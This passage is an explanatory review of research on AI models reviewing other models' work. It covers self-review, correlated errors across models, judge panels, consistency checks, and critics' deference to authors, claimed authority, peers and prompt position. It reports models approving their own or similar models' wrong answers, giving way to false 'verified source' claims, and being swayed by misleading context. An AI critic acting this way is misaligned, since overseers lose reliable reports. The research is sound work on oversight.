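### A new conversation with the same model

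The simplest remedy is to give the work to the same model in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. The work then no longer appears in the model's own turn, where it would trigger self-attribution bias. The reviewer also doesn't see the reasoning behind the work, which might lead it to the same conclusion. Khullar and colleagues consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid this way. The new conversation still needs the task description, and it takes slightly more computation than a follow-up question in the old one, where the software can reuse stored results. Anthropic followed the same principle when it used one model in separate roles as generator and evaluator.

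A model can still judge its own work poorly in a new conversation. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own solutions in Tanveer's test, it was too strict, rejecting 35% of its correct answers.

There is little direct evidence that a model finds more faults when it reviews its work in a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with planted errors. Reviews in a new conversation had an F1 score of 28.6%. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which is not significantly different, while a second review there scored clearly worse, at 21.7%. Song originally reported a significant advantage over both, but the advantage over a single review was no longer significant after Song excluded one set of results with unreliable records.

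This test may understate the benefit because separate sessions planted the errors after the model wrote the originals, so the model was not reviewing mistakes it had made in that conversation. If Khullar's results apply here, self-attribution bias tends to disappear in this kind of test.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* compares having a model review its own work in a new conversation with having a different model review it. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly better than Claude's 28.6% in a new conversation. But the two models found partly different errors. One review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors in total, while two new-conversation reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from combining different models.

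Moving to a new conversation didn't noticeably change which errors Claude found. Two reviews by Claude in new conversations shared 52% of their findings on average, and a review in a new conversation shared 60% with one in the original conversation. Reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46% of their findings.

Lu and colleagues found a larger advantage for using a different model as the judge. They gave each judge only a problem and an answer, as in a new conversation, and estimated how much accuracy would improve if the model that wrote the answer kept trying until the judge approved. The estimated improvement was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when a model from another family judged them. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. How much a judge from another family helps depends on whether its errors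 are correlated with those of the model it judges.

The reviewer's ability matters too. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 contest problems. A reviewer then received only the problem and the draft, and returned a final program without running any code.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Solved after review |
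|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 solved 15 more problems when it reviewed its own drafts and 21 more when Claude reviewed them, so inexpensive self-review produced most of the improvement. Claude solved no more problems when it reviewed its own drafts and ten fewer when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. These results measure the effect of revision, not how well a model finds faults. They also suggest using Claude alone as an alternative to choosing a better reviewer for GPT-5.5. Claude solved 106 problems by itself at about 23 cents each, whereas having GPT-5.5 write and Claude review solved 104 at about 44 cents each.

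## When different models make the same mistakes

A programmer who doesn't trust a model to review its own code can ask a different model, but the second model can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. If it also fails to think of a string that ends in its longest run, it will approve the faulty `longest_run` too, and the programmer will have two approvals of a function that doesn't work.

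Two models have *correlated errors* when they go wrong on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one of them critiques the other's work, it approves the mistakes they share. The models may have learned the same misconception from similar training text, or the items may be hard for any model.

### How much the overlap matters

Suppose an author model and a critic answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each is wrong on 20% of them, and the critic objects whenever the two answers differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ* (0 if the errors are independent), then

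share of items both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both error rates at 20%, this comes to 4% + 16% × *ρ*.

| Correlation | Questions both get wrong | Share of the author's mistakes that the critic also makes | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 88 | 44% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 136 | 68% | 16% |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 20% |

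The critic catches 160 of the author's 200 mistakes if their errors are independent, but only 64 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The last column shows how informative the critic's agreement is. The author is wrong 20% of the time, and agreement from a critic with identical errors leaves that rate unchanged.

A critic whose errors are less correlated with the author's can still be a worse critic. Suppose one critic is wrong on 10% of the questions and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the author's, while another is wrong on 30% with a correlation of 0.2. By the formula, the first critic makes 40% of the author's mistakes and the second makes 48%. The second also objects to 25% of the author's right answers, compared with 2.5% for the first.

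The calculation treats a critic as a second set of answers. A critic that reads the author's reasoning may notice a bad step in a problem it would have got wrong itself, so it can do better than the table suggests. It can also do worse, if reading that reasoning leads it to abandon a correct answer.

### Measuring similarity between models

How correlated are real models' errors? Counting how often two models agree doesn't answer this, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

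similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy as the models being compared would give the same answer. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If the two models being compared have that accuracy and agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. If they are each right only half the time, the expected agreement is 33.3%, and the same 80% agreement gives a similarity of 0.70.

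Unlike an older measure, which counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It can also use the probabilities that models assign to the options. If one model is split 51 to 49 between two options and another is split 49 to 51, CAPA puts their agreement at about 50%, whereas comparing only their top choices would give zero.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions, once with multiple-choice options and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

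Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The pattern also held between model families. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, its score still correlated with its similarity to the judge, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge.

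As with self-preference, missing knowledge may explain part of this, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues point out that their results are correlations, and that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, even after the correction for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

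Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models pick the same answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs of the 71 models did so 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies.

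Shared mistakes can become rarer even as the correlation rises, because better models make fewer mistakes. By the formula above, two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 8.8% of items. If each model's error rate falls to 5% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, they are both wrong on 3.1%. The user gets fewer undetected mistakes, but the critic now misses 62% of the author's mistakes instead of 44%, so it contributes less than before.

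Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, but a test from November 2026 suggests that newer models still fail on the same tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent coding models 280 series of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. For 16% of the series, none of the ten models completed the series on the first attempt, and for another 16%, all ten did. If the models had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one series in each group. Much of this overlap probably comes from some series being harder than others, which is also a reason a second model may not succeed where the first fails.

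### Judges that overrate weaker models

Kim and colleagues worked out how correlated errors affect a judge that marks another model's answer as correct if it matches the judge's own. For example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks two other models, one weaker and one stronger.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the judge is right | 56 | 78 |
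| Right where the judge is wrong | 4 | 12 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Gives the same wrong answer as the judge | 10 | 5 |
| Score from the judge | 66 | 83 |

The weaker model gains ten marks for wrong answers that match the judge's and loses four for right answers that don't. The stronger model gains five and loses twelve in the same way. On the real data, judges likewise tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. They overrated weaker models most when those models came from the judge's own company or model family.

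A critic that solves the task itself and compares answers has the same weakness. A critic that has to supply a failing input or identify a false step is better protected, because a correct answer that differs from its own won't contain the fault it needs to show. This second kind of critic can still miss a wrong answer that matches its own.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

If a critic shares too many mistakes with the model it critiques, a developer might use a panel of critics and take the majority verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

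The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same strengths and weaknesses erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have a mean correlation of *r* between their errors, then

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

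The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes.

The formula comes from how averaging cancels random errors, which it does less well when votes are correlated than when they are independent. Nine judges with this correlation reduce random variation about as much as 2.18 independent judges would. Five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, and as the panel grows, the number approaches a limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Halving the correlation would help far more than adding judges, since nine judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

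The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated and that the judges' error rates are similar. The error rates were fairly close, ranging from 28% to 36%, but the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore repeated the calculation with a method that doesn't assume equal correlations and got 2.16.

A larger uncertainty is what counts as an error. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and Kohli's method counted it as a mistake when the models shared a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It did no better when the task was to choose the better of two answers, where it was worth 1.99 votes.

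Mixing judges from different model families helped surprisingly little. The mean correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items, and when Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

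Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If equally accurate judges made independent errors, their unanimous answers would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. The judges voted separately, so discussion did not cause this agreement. Discussion can add further agreement without adding evidence.

### Verdicts and findings

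Kohli's result concerns verdicts, which a panel combines by voting, whereas findings can be collected. If two critics both fail the Harbour Road note, one for the false inference and the other for the missing hospital, their verdicts agree but the editor learns of two faults. A critic whose verdicts add almost nothing to a panel may therefore still be worth having for its findings. Kohli notes that the correlation may differ in tasks such as code review.

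Findings from different models do overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares comments that people and models made on the same scientific papers. Pairs of comments from different models matched 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs from different people. Even two identical lists of five distinct points would produce only 5 matches among the 25 possible pairs, or 20%, so the models may have raised many of the same points, while the human reviewers mostly raised different ones.

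### The shared mistake that no consistency check reveals

Measuring correlated errors normally requires knowing the right answers, which a developer who needs a critic doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues looked for ways to detect shared mistakes without those answers. They had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true.

Their main method pairs each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one is true. For example, a model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and we can count it without knowing which claim is true. The rate at which this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of shared mistakes can't be lower.

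Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check reveals those 6 mistakes. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so they agree with each other and neither contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues call this a *shared flip*.

No consistency check can reveal a shared flip. If two critics accept the claim that trips along Harbour Road became safer and reject its negation, they give the same verdicts that two correct critics would give if the trips had become safer. To tell whether the critics are right, the editor needs evidence beyond their verdicts, such as the number of injuries per trip.

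After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", the check revealed between 30% and 78% of shared mistakes, depending on the dataset. A more consistent model isn't necessarily a safer critic, because its mistakes leave fewer contradictions to find.

To find the remaining mistakes, the researchers tried ranking the claims both models had accepted, from most to least likely to be false. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. A detector trained on examples of shared mistakes ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On types of claim it hadn't been trained on, this fell to about 65%.

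A simpler method was to start by checking the claims the probes were least confident about. It did better than the trained detector with one kind of probe and worse with another. Of the 10% of claims it ranked as most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. This ranking would help a person decide what to check first, but most of the shared mistakes would still be among the claims nobody checked. Probes also require access to a model's internal workings, which users of most commercial models don't have.

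Both models in the study judged claims that someone else had written. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's own work, as it does in critique.

### Why a change of family may change little

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether choosing models from different families reduced shared mistakes. With one kind of probe, the mean correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the mean correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 between them, but the share of false claims accepted by both rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the paired models were similar in size, choosing different families had no clear benefit with either kind of probe.

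The formula at the start of this section helps explain this. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of items they both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and using a critic that is wrong 15% of the time lowers it to 8.1%. Improving the critic's accuracy by five percentage points therefore helps about as much as this change of family. Individual pairs differed far more than the averages did. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking which companies made the models.

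### Rubber Duck and the missing comparison

The best-known evidence in favour of mixing families comes from Rubber Duck, the critic in GitHub's coding assistant that reviews work by a model from another family. GitHub tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large, difficult problems from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work and GPT-5.4 reviewed it. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model working without a critic. That is,

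(score of Sonnet with the critic − score of Sonnet) / (score of Opus − score of Sonnet) = 0.747.

For example, if Sonnet had solved 50% of the problems and Opus 54%, the pair would have solved about 53%. The critic helped more with problems that involved at least three files and would normally take at least 70 steps. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on these, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

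In GitHub's examples, the critic found real and serious faults. One was a scheduler that would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. Another was a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which silently dropped three of the four categories from every search.

These results are good evidence that adding GPT-5.4 as a critic helped Sonnet. GitHub attributes the benefit to the perspective of a different model family, but GPT-5.4 may simply be a good reviewer, and any competent review might have helped. Separating these explanations would require comparing GPT-5.4 with an equally strong Claude critic given the same task, instructions and budget. GitHub reports no such comparison, and it published no new test results when it added a Claude critic for GPT sessions in May 2026.

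Two critics can find different faults for reasons other than coming from different model families. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a code review in which an OpenAI system and Claude Opus each found problems that the other missed. It doesn't attribute this to the difference in family, partly because nobody had run the same model twice to see how much its findings varied by chance. The two reviewers also had different budgets, and only one could run code.

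### Studies that come closer

One way to separate the effect of a different reviewer from that of a stronger one is to have two models each review their own work and the other's. Comparing the total gain from self-review with the total from cross-review roughly cancels out the models' strengths, because each model reviews once in each total. Xiang and colleagues' test on contest programs has this design. The number of solved problems rose by 15 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts and did not change when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own. When they reviewed each other's drafts, the number rose by 21 in one case and fell by 10 in the other, a total gain of 11. On this calculation, exchanging reviewers brought no benefit, although a difference of four problems is too small to show that it did harm. The test also measured how well the models revised drafts rather than how well they found faults.

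Another approach is to keep the judge the same and change whose work it judges. Lu and colleagues did this with 21 models in the study that found the largest benefit from judges of another family. They also compared the text of the models' solutions and found that the more a judge's solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more of that model's wrong answers it accepted, even when the two came from different families. This is some of the best evidence that a judge's difference from the model it judges matters in itself.

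Changing the author also changes the mistakes, so this evidence isn't conclusive. A strong model's wrong answers are probably subtler than those of a weaker model from another family, so any judge would find them harder to catch. Lu and colleagues also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the same company made both.

Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment used newer models and a more careful design. Each of the ten models supplied 109 faulty pieces of code, each paired with a correct piece it had written for the same request. All ten then reviewed every piece without knowing which model had written it, and could write and run their own tests.

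The three GPT models were much stricter with other models' code than with their own, but hardly better at telling good code from bad. They accepted between 68% and 82% of their own faulty code and only 37% to 52% of the other models', but they also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct code and 45% to 61% of the others'. For each GPT model, the share of faulty code it rejected was 30 to 36 percentage points higher for other models' code than for its own, and the share of correct code it rejected was 27 to 31 points higher. These results therefore support cross-model review less strongly than they first seem to.

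The results for Claude Opus 5.5 were more encouraging, since it accepted 91% of its own faulty code but 75% of other models'. It was the best reviewer overall, yet it rejected only 23% of all the faulty code, along with 8% of the correct code. The faulty code was difficult to judge because each model had submitted its code as finished. The sample therefore excludes mistakes that the models had noticed and corrected, which makes self-review look less effective.

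A weak reviewer may not help, even if it is a different model from the author. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model, was no better than Claude at finding planted errors in Claude's work.

### Making a critic differ in other ways

A critic from the same model family as the author can still avoid some of the author's mistakes. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why a model can usefully check work by a copy of itself. The checker can compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they disagree. It can concentrate on one claim, look up a source or do a calculation that the author skipped, and follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures. The list can include requirements that every attempt missed, which comparing the attempts would not reveal.

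Giving critics different evidence may matter more than using different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites a test of 2,880 scenarios in which a system had to approve or reject proposals. When different models voted after reading the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of the risky proposals. When the system used independent sources instead, it approved 22.9%. Similarly, a critic from any company would need the city's report to discover the hospital missing from the Harbour Road note.

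## When the critic defers to the author, to authority or to other models

A critic whose errors are independent of the author's can still approve the author's mistakes through *deference*, which means accepting a claim because of who made it or how they put it, without checking it. Suppose a critic of the Harbour Road note has worked out that the risk per trip rose by a quarter. The author replies that a senior traffic analyst considers the road safer, and the critic withdraws its finding, even though nothing in the reply affects the arithmetic.

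### Deference and justified updating

A critic should sometimes revise its judgment. The same critique contains a mistaken objection that the note gives no figure for trips before the lanes. If the author points to the 500,000 in the second sentence, the critic can find the figure there and withdraw the objection. This update is justified because the critic can check the author's reason, and the check would fail if the author were wrong.

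Trusting an expert can also be reasonable, because experts are right more often than other people, and someone with no way to check a claim may do best to believe them. But an editor who asks for a review already knows that the author believes the note. If the critic passes the note because the author sounds sure, the editor gets the author's opinion back and mistakes it for a second opinion.

In any single case, deference and updating look the same, since both end with the critic agreeing. Researchers can tell them apart by varying whether the claim is true. A critic that checks claims will accept more of the true ones than the false ones, while a critic that defers will move towards a claim whether or not it is true.

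Deference also differs from two failings described earlier. Anthropic's evaluator dismissed its own findings without outside pressure, and self-attribution bias affects how a model judges its own work.

### The author's reasoning

A developer can show the critic the reasoning that the author model wrote before answering. The critic might use this reasoning to find a bad step, or might take a fluent argument as a sign that the answer is right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested which happens in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Ten models judged answers to 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical. Each model judged the answers once without the author model's reasoning and once with it, and had no answer key.

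The table shows some of the results for one set of factual questions.

| Author model (share of answers right) | Judge | Answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct verdicts, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (23.2%) | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4%) | GPT-4o | 52.8% → 91.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
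| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% → 69.8% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

The small judge accepted almost every answer once it saw the reasoning. A weak author's reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it often exposed the author's mistakes. But reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 misled Claude too. By these figures, Claude accepted about 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%.

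A further test suggests that the judges responded partly to how the reasoning read. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were correct.

The judges in these experiments are older models, and they had to give a verdict without reasoning first. A critic that can work through the problem has a better chance of noticing a false step. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that more information makes a critic more accurate, especially if the author is good at sounding right.

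### Descriptions and earlier verdicts

A critic often receives work with a description of who wrote it, what is at stake or what an earlier check found. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code fixed and changed only this context. Eight models judged whether short pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. In C and C++, the test used 435 functions with a known security fault and 435 harmless counterparts.

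Each kind of context had a reassuring version and an alarming one:

- The prompt named the code's author as a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, or as a newly hired junior developer. A difference here is a *halo effect*.
- The prompt pointed out that recognising safe code prevents delays, or that missing a fault can lead to a security breach. A difference here is a *framing effect*.
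- The prompt reported that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, or that it had marked it vulnerable. A difference here is an *anchoring effect*.

The table shows how many percentage points more of the real faults a model reported under the alarming version than under the reassuring one.

| Model | Author | Stakes | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +18 | +35 | +41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +14 | +28 |
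| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +20 | +4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 | +21 | −9 |

A negative figure means the model reacted against the context. GPT-5.2, for example, reported fewer of the faults when an earlier analysis had called the code vulnerable. This is no more independent than following the suggestion, because the suggestion changes the verdict either way. The context can also have an effect when the figure is near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 12 faults in the expert's code that it reported in the junior developer's, and missed 15 in the junior developer's code that it reported in the expert's, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

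Some of this context might justify looking harder, since a junior developer may well make more mistakes and an earlier warning deserves attention. Shahriar and colleagues point out that looking harder at harmless code would find nothing, so it shouldn't produce more false alarms. But across all the models and contexts, each extra percentage point of real faults reported came with an extra 0.99 points of harmless functions wrongly reported. The context changed how willing the models were to call code vulnerable, but hardly changed how well they could tell vulnerable code from harmless code.

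GPT-5.2 sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In nine cases, it called vulnerable code safe under the neutral prompt and when the code was attributed to a junior developer, but vulnerable when it was attributed to an expert. Its explanation named the real fault in two of these cases, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. One program would crash if its input contained duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a memory error that didn't exist. A scorer who checked only the verdict would have marked this answer correct.

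Author descriptions and earlier verdicts influenced the models more when finding a fault required following the program's state, as with a division by zero, than when the fault had a recognisable pattern. This fits the idea that a model relies more on context when it is unsure about the code. The models could give only ten words of explanation, which may have limited their analysis. Shahriar and colleagues also warn that deliberately misleading descriptions can make models detect fewer faults, and that telling a model to ignore them does not reliably prevent this.

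### Claimed authority

Developers have worked to stop models from agreeing with whatever a user asserts, which is known as *sycophancy*. A critic that resists its user may still defer to a claim from a supposed source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found this with eight models. They took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer, without offering evidence or naming the source.

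Grok-4.20 changed 87.5% of its correct answers to match the note, GPT-5.4 changed 44.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 0.6%. The other five models changed between 45% and 83%.

The researchers then replaced the source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. GPT-5.4 gave the wrong answer 34.5 percentage points more often than usual when the source endorsed it, but 3.1 points less often when the user did. Grok-4.20 gave it 79.6 points more often with the source and 0.8 points more often with the user. A developer who tested either model only with such a user would conclude that it hardly deferred at all. Qwen3.5, however, deferred to users nearly as much as to sources.

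Kumar and Chopra tested whether models process a user's endorsement of a claim differently from a source's. They recorded the internal activity of several open models with and without each endorsement. They averaged the difference to get a *direction*, a pattern of activity associated with that endorsement, and then removed this pattern while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. The separation was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by about as much as removing the user direction did.

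So deference to sources and agreement with users are at least partly separate tendencies, and a critic needs a test for each. Testing for deference to sources matters more as critics get more tools, because search results and earlier tool outputs can also contain claims that someone has verified something. If the injury figures in the Harbour Road note were labelled as verified by the city, a critic might not open the report that mentions the missing hospital.

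The trivia test can't show how much a critic should trust its sources. A critic needs to learn from reliable documents. After removing the source direction, Kumar and Chopra did not check whether the models still benefited from correct sources.

### Other models' opinions

The judges in Kohli's panel of nine voted separately. When critics see one another's verdicts before giving their own, agreement can also come from conformity. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured conformity in 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after the prompt reported what other models had said. The researchers wrote these opinions themselves to control what the group claimed.

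When four peers gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the questions they had answered correctly in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The rate was 54.8% on GPQA, which has harder science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. A single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of the correct MMLU answers.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Hussain and Nielbo therefore separately examined the MMLU answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. Four disagreeing peers still overturned 14.7% of these, so guessing explains only part of the effect.

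One dissenter who gave the right answer reduced the rate from 22.8% to 15.3%. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer helped much less, which suggests that the content of the dissent mattered more than the disagreement itself.

The rate again varied widely between models, from 1.8% for the steadiest to 83.7% for the most compliant on MMLU. More accurate models conformed less, but larger ones didn't. A model could be steady on one task and compliant on another. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, for example, held out best on both multiple-choice sets but gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA. A developer therefore can't choose a critic by its size or by a test on a different kind of task.

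### Where in the conversation the claim appears

A critic can read an author's claim before the work, after it or just before giving a verdict. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured the effect of position by putting the same wrong claim at different points in a prompt. The experiment used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts.

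A bare claim, such as "The answer is B", caused the most errors when it came just before the model answered. The error rate was then 21.7%, compared with 10.9% when the claim came at the start, in the system message (the developer's standing instructions). Adding a persuasive but false argument reversed the pattern. The error rate was 67.2% when the claim and argument came just before the question, and 40.4% when they came after the answer options. Moving the text between the system message and the start of the user's message changed the error rate by only a few percentage points, so position mattered much more than whose message contained the text.

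If critics behave the same way, putting the author's explanation before the work is risky, because it can shape how the critic reads everything that follows. Ending the prompt with "the author believes this is correct" is also risky. But the finding comes from one model answering exam questions, so developers should test the prompt order with the critic they plan to use.

Attributing a bare claim to the session's organiser or a named professor, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points, with little difference between the two. Stating the claim plainly instead of hedging it raised the rate by 16 points. Plain statements may be more persuasive than both hedged and emphatic ones. That would reconcile Ni's result with Hussain and Nielbo's conformity study, in which peers who professed great certainty were *less* persuasive than peers who just gave their answer.

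### Resisting wrong claims and accepting right ones

A critic that never moved would be immune to all this pressure, but it would also never withdraw a false alarm. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measure two quantities:

- *resistance* is the share of its right answers that a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong answer;
- *receptivity* is the share of its wrong answers that a model corrects when its peers all give the right answer.

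On MMLU, the 23 models averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity. The researchers then tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity, four from earlier research and one of their own. Every prompt that reliably raised resistance on MMLU also lowered receptivity, usually by more. A prompt called Reflection had the largest effect, raising resistance by 7.9 points and lowering receptivity by 15.3.

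Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the critic is right when it disagrees with someone. Suppose a critic and an author disagree about 100 items, exactly one of them is right about each, and the critic is right about a share *q*. If *R* is the critic's resistance and *C* is its receptivity, then

share of items on which the critic ends up right = *qR* + (1 − *q*)*C*.

If the critic starts out correct on 80 of the 100, it keeps 60 of those and accepts correction on 12 of the other 20, so it ends up correct on 72. With Reflection, it keeps 66 and accepts correction on 9, for a total of 75. If it starts out correct on only 50, it ends up correct on 67 without Reflection and 64 with it.

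The prompt helps when the extra right answers it keeps outnumber the corrections it loses. This happens when 0.079*q* > 0.153(1 − *q*), or *q* > 66%. The table gives this threshold for all five prompts.

| Prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | Helps if the critic is right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% of disagreements |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
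| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 71% |

These figures come from tests on exam questions with groups of four peers, so the thresholds will differ for a critic facing one author. The same reasoning still applies, though. The stronger a critic is relative to the author, the less it should defer.

The calculation also weights both kinds of mistake equally. In a review, giving up a right answer means dropping a real finding, and keeping a wrong one means insisting on a false alarm. If dropping a real finding is five times as bad as insisting on a false alarm, Reflection helps whenever the critic is right in more than 28% of disagreements.

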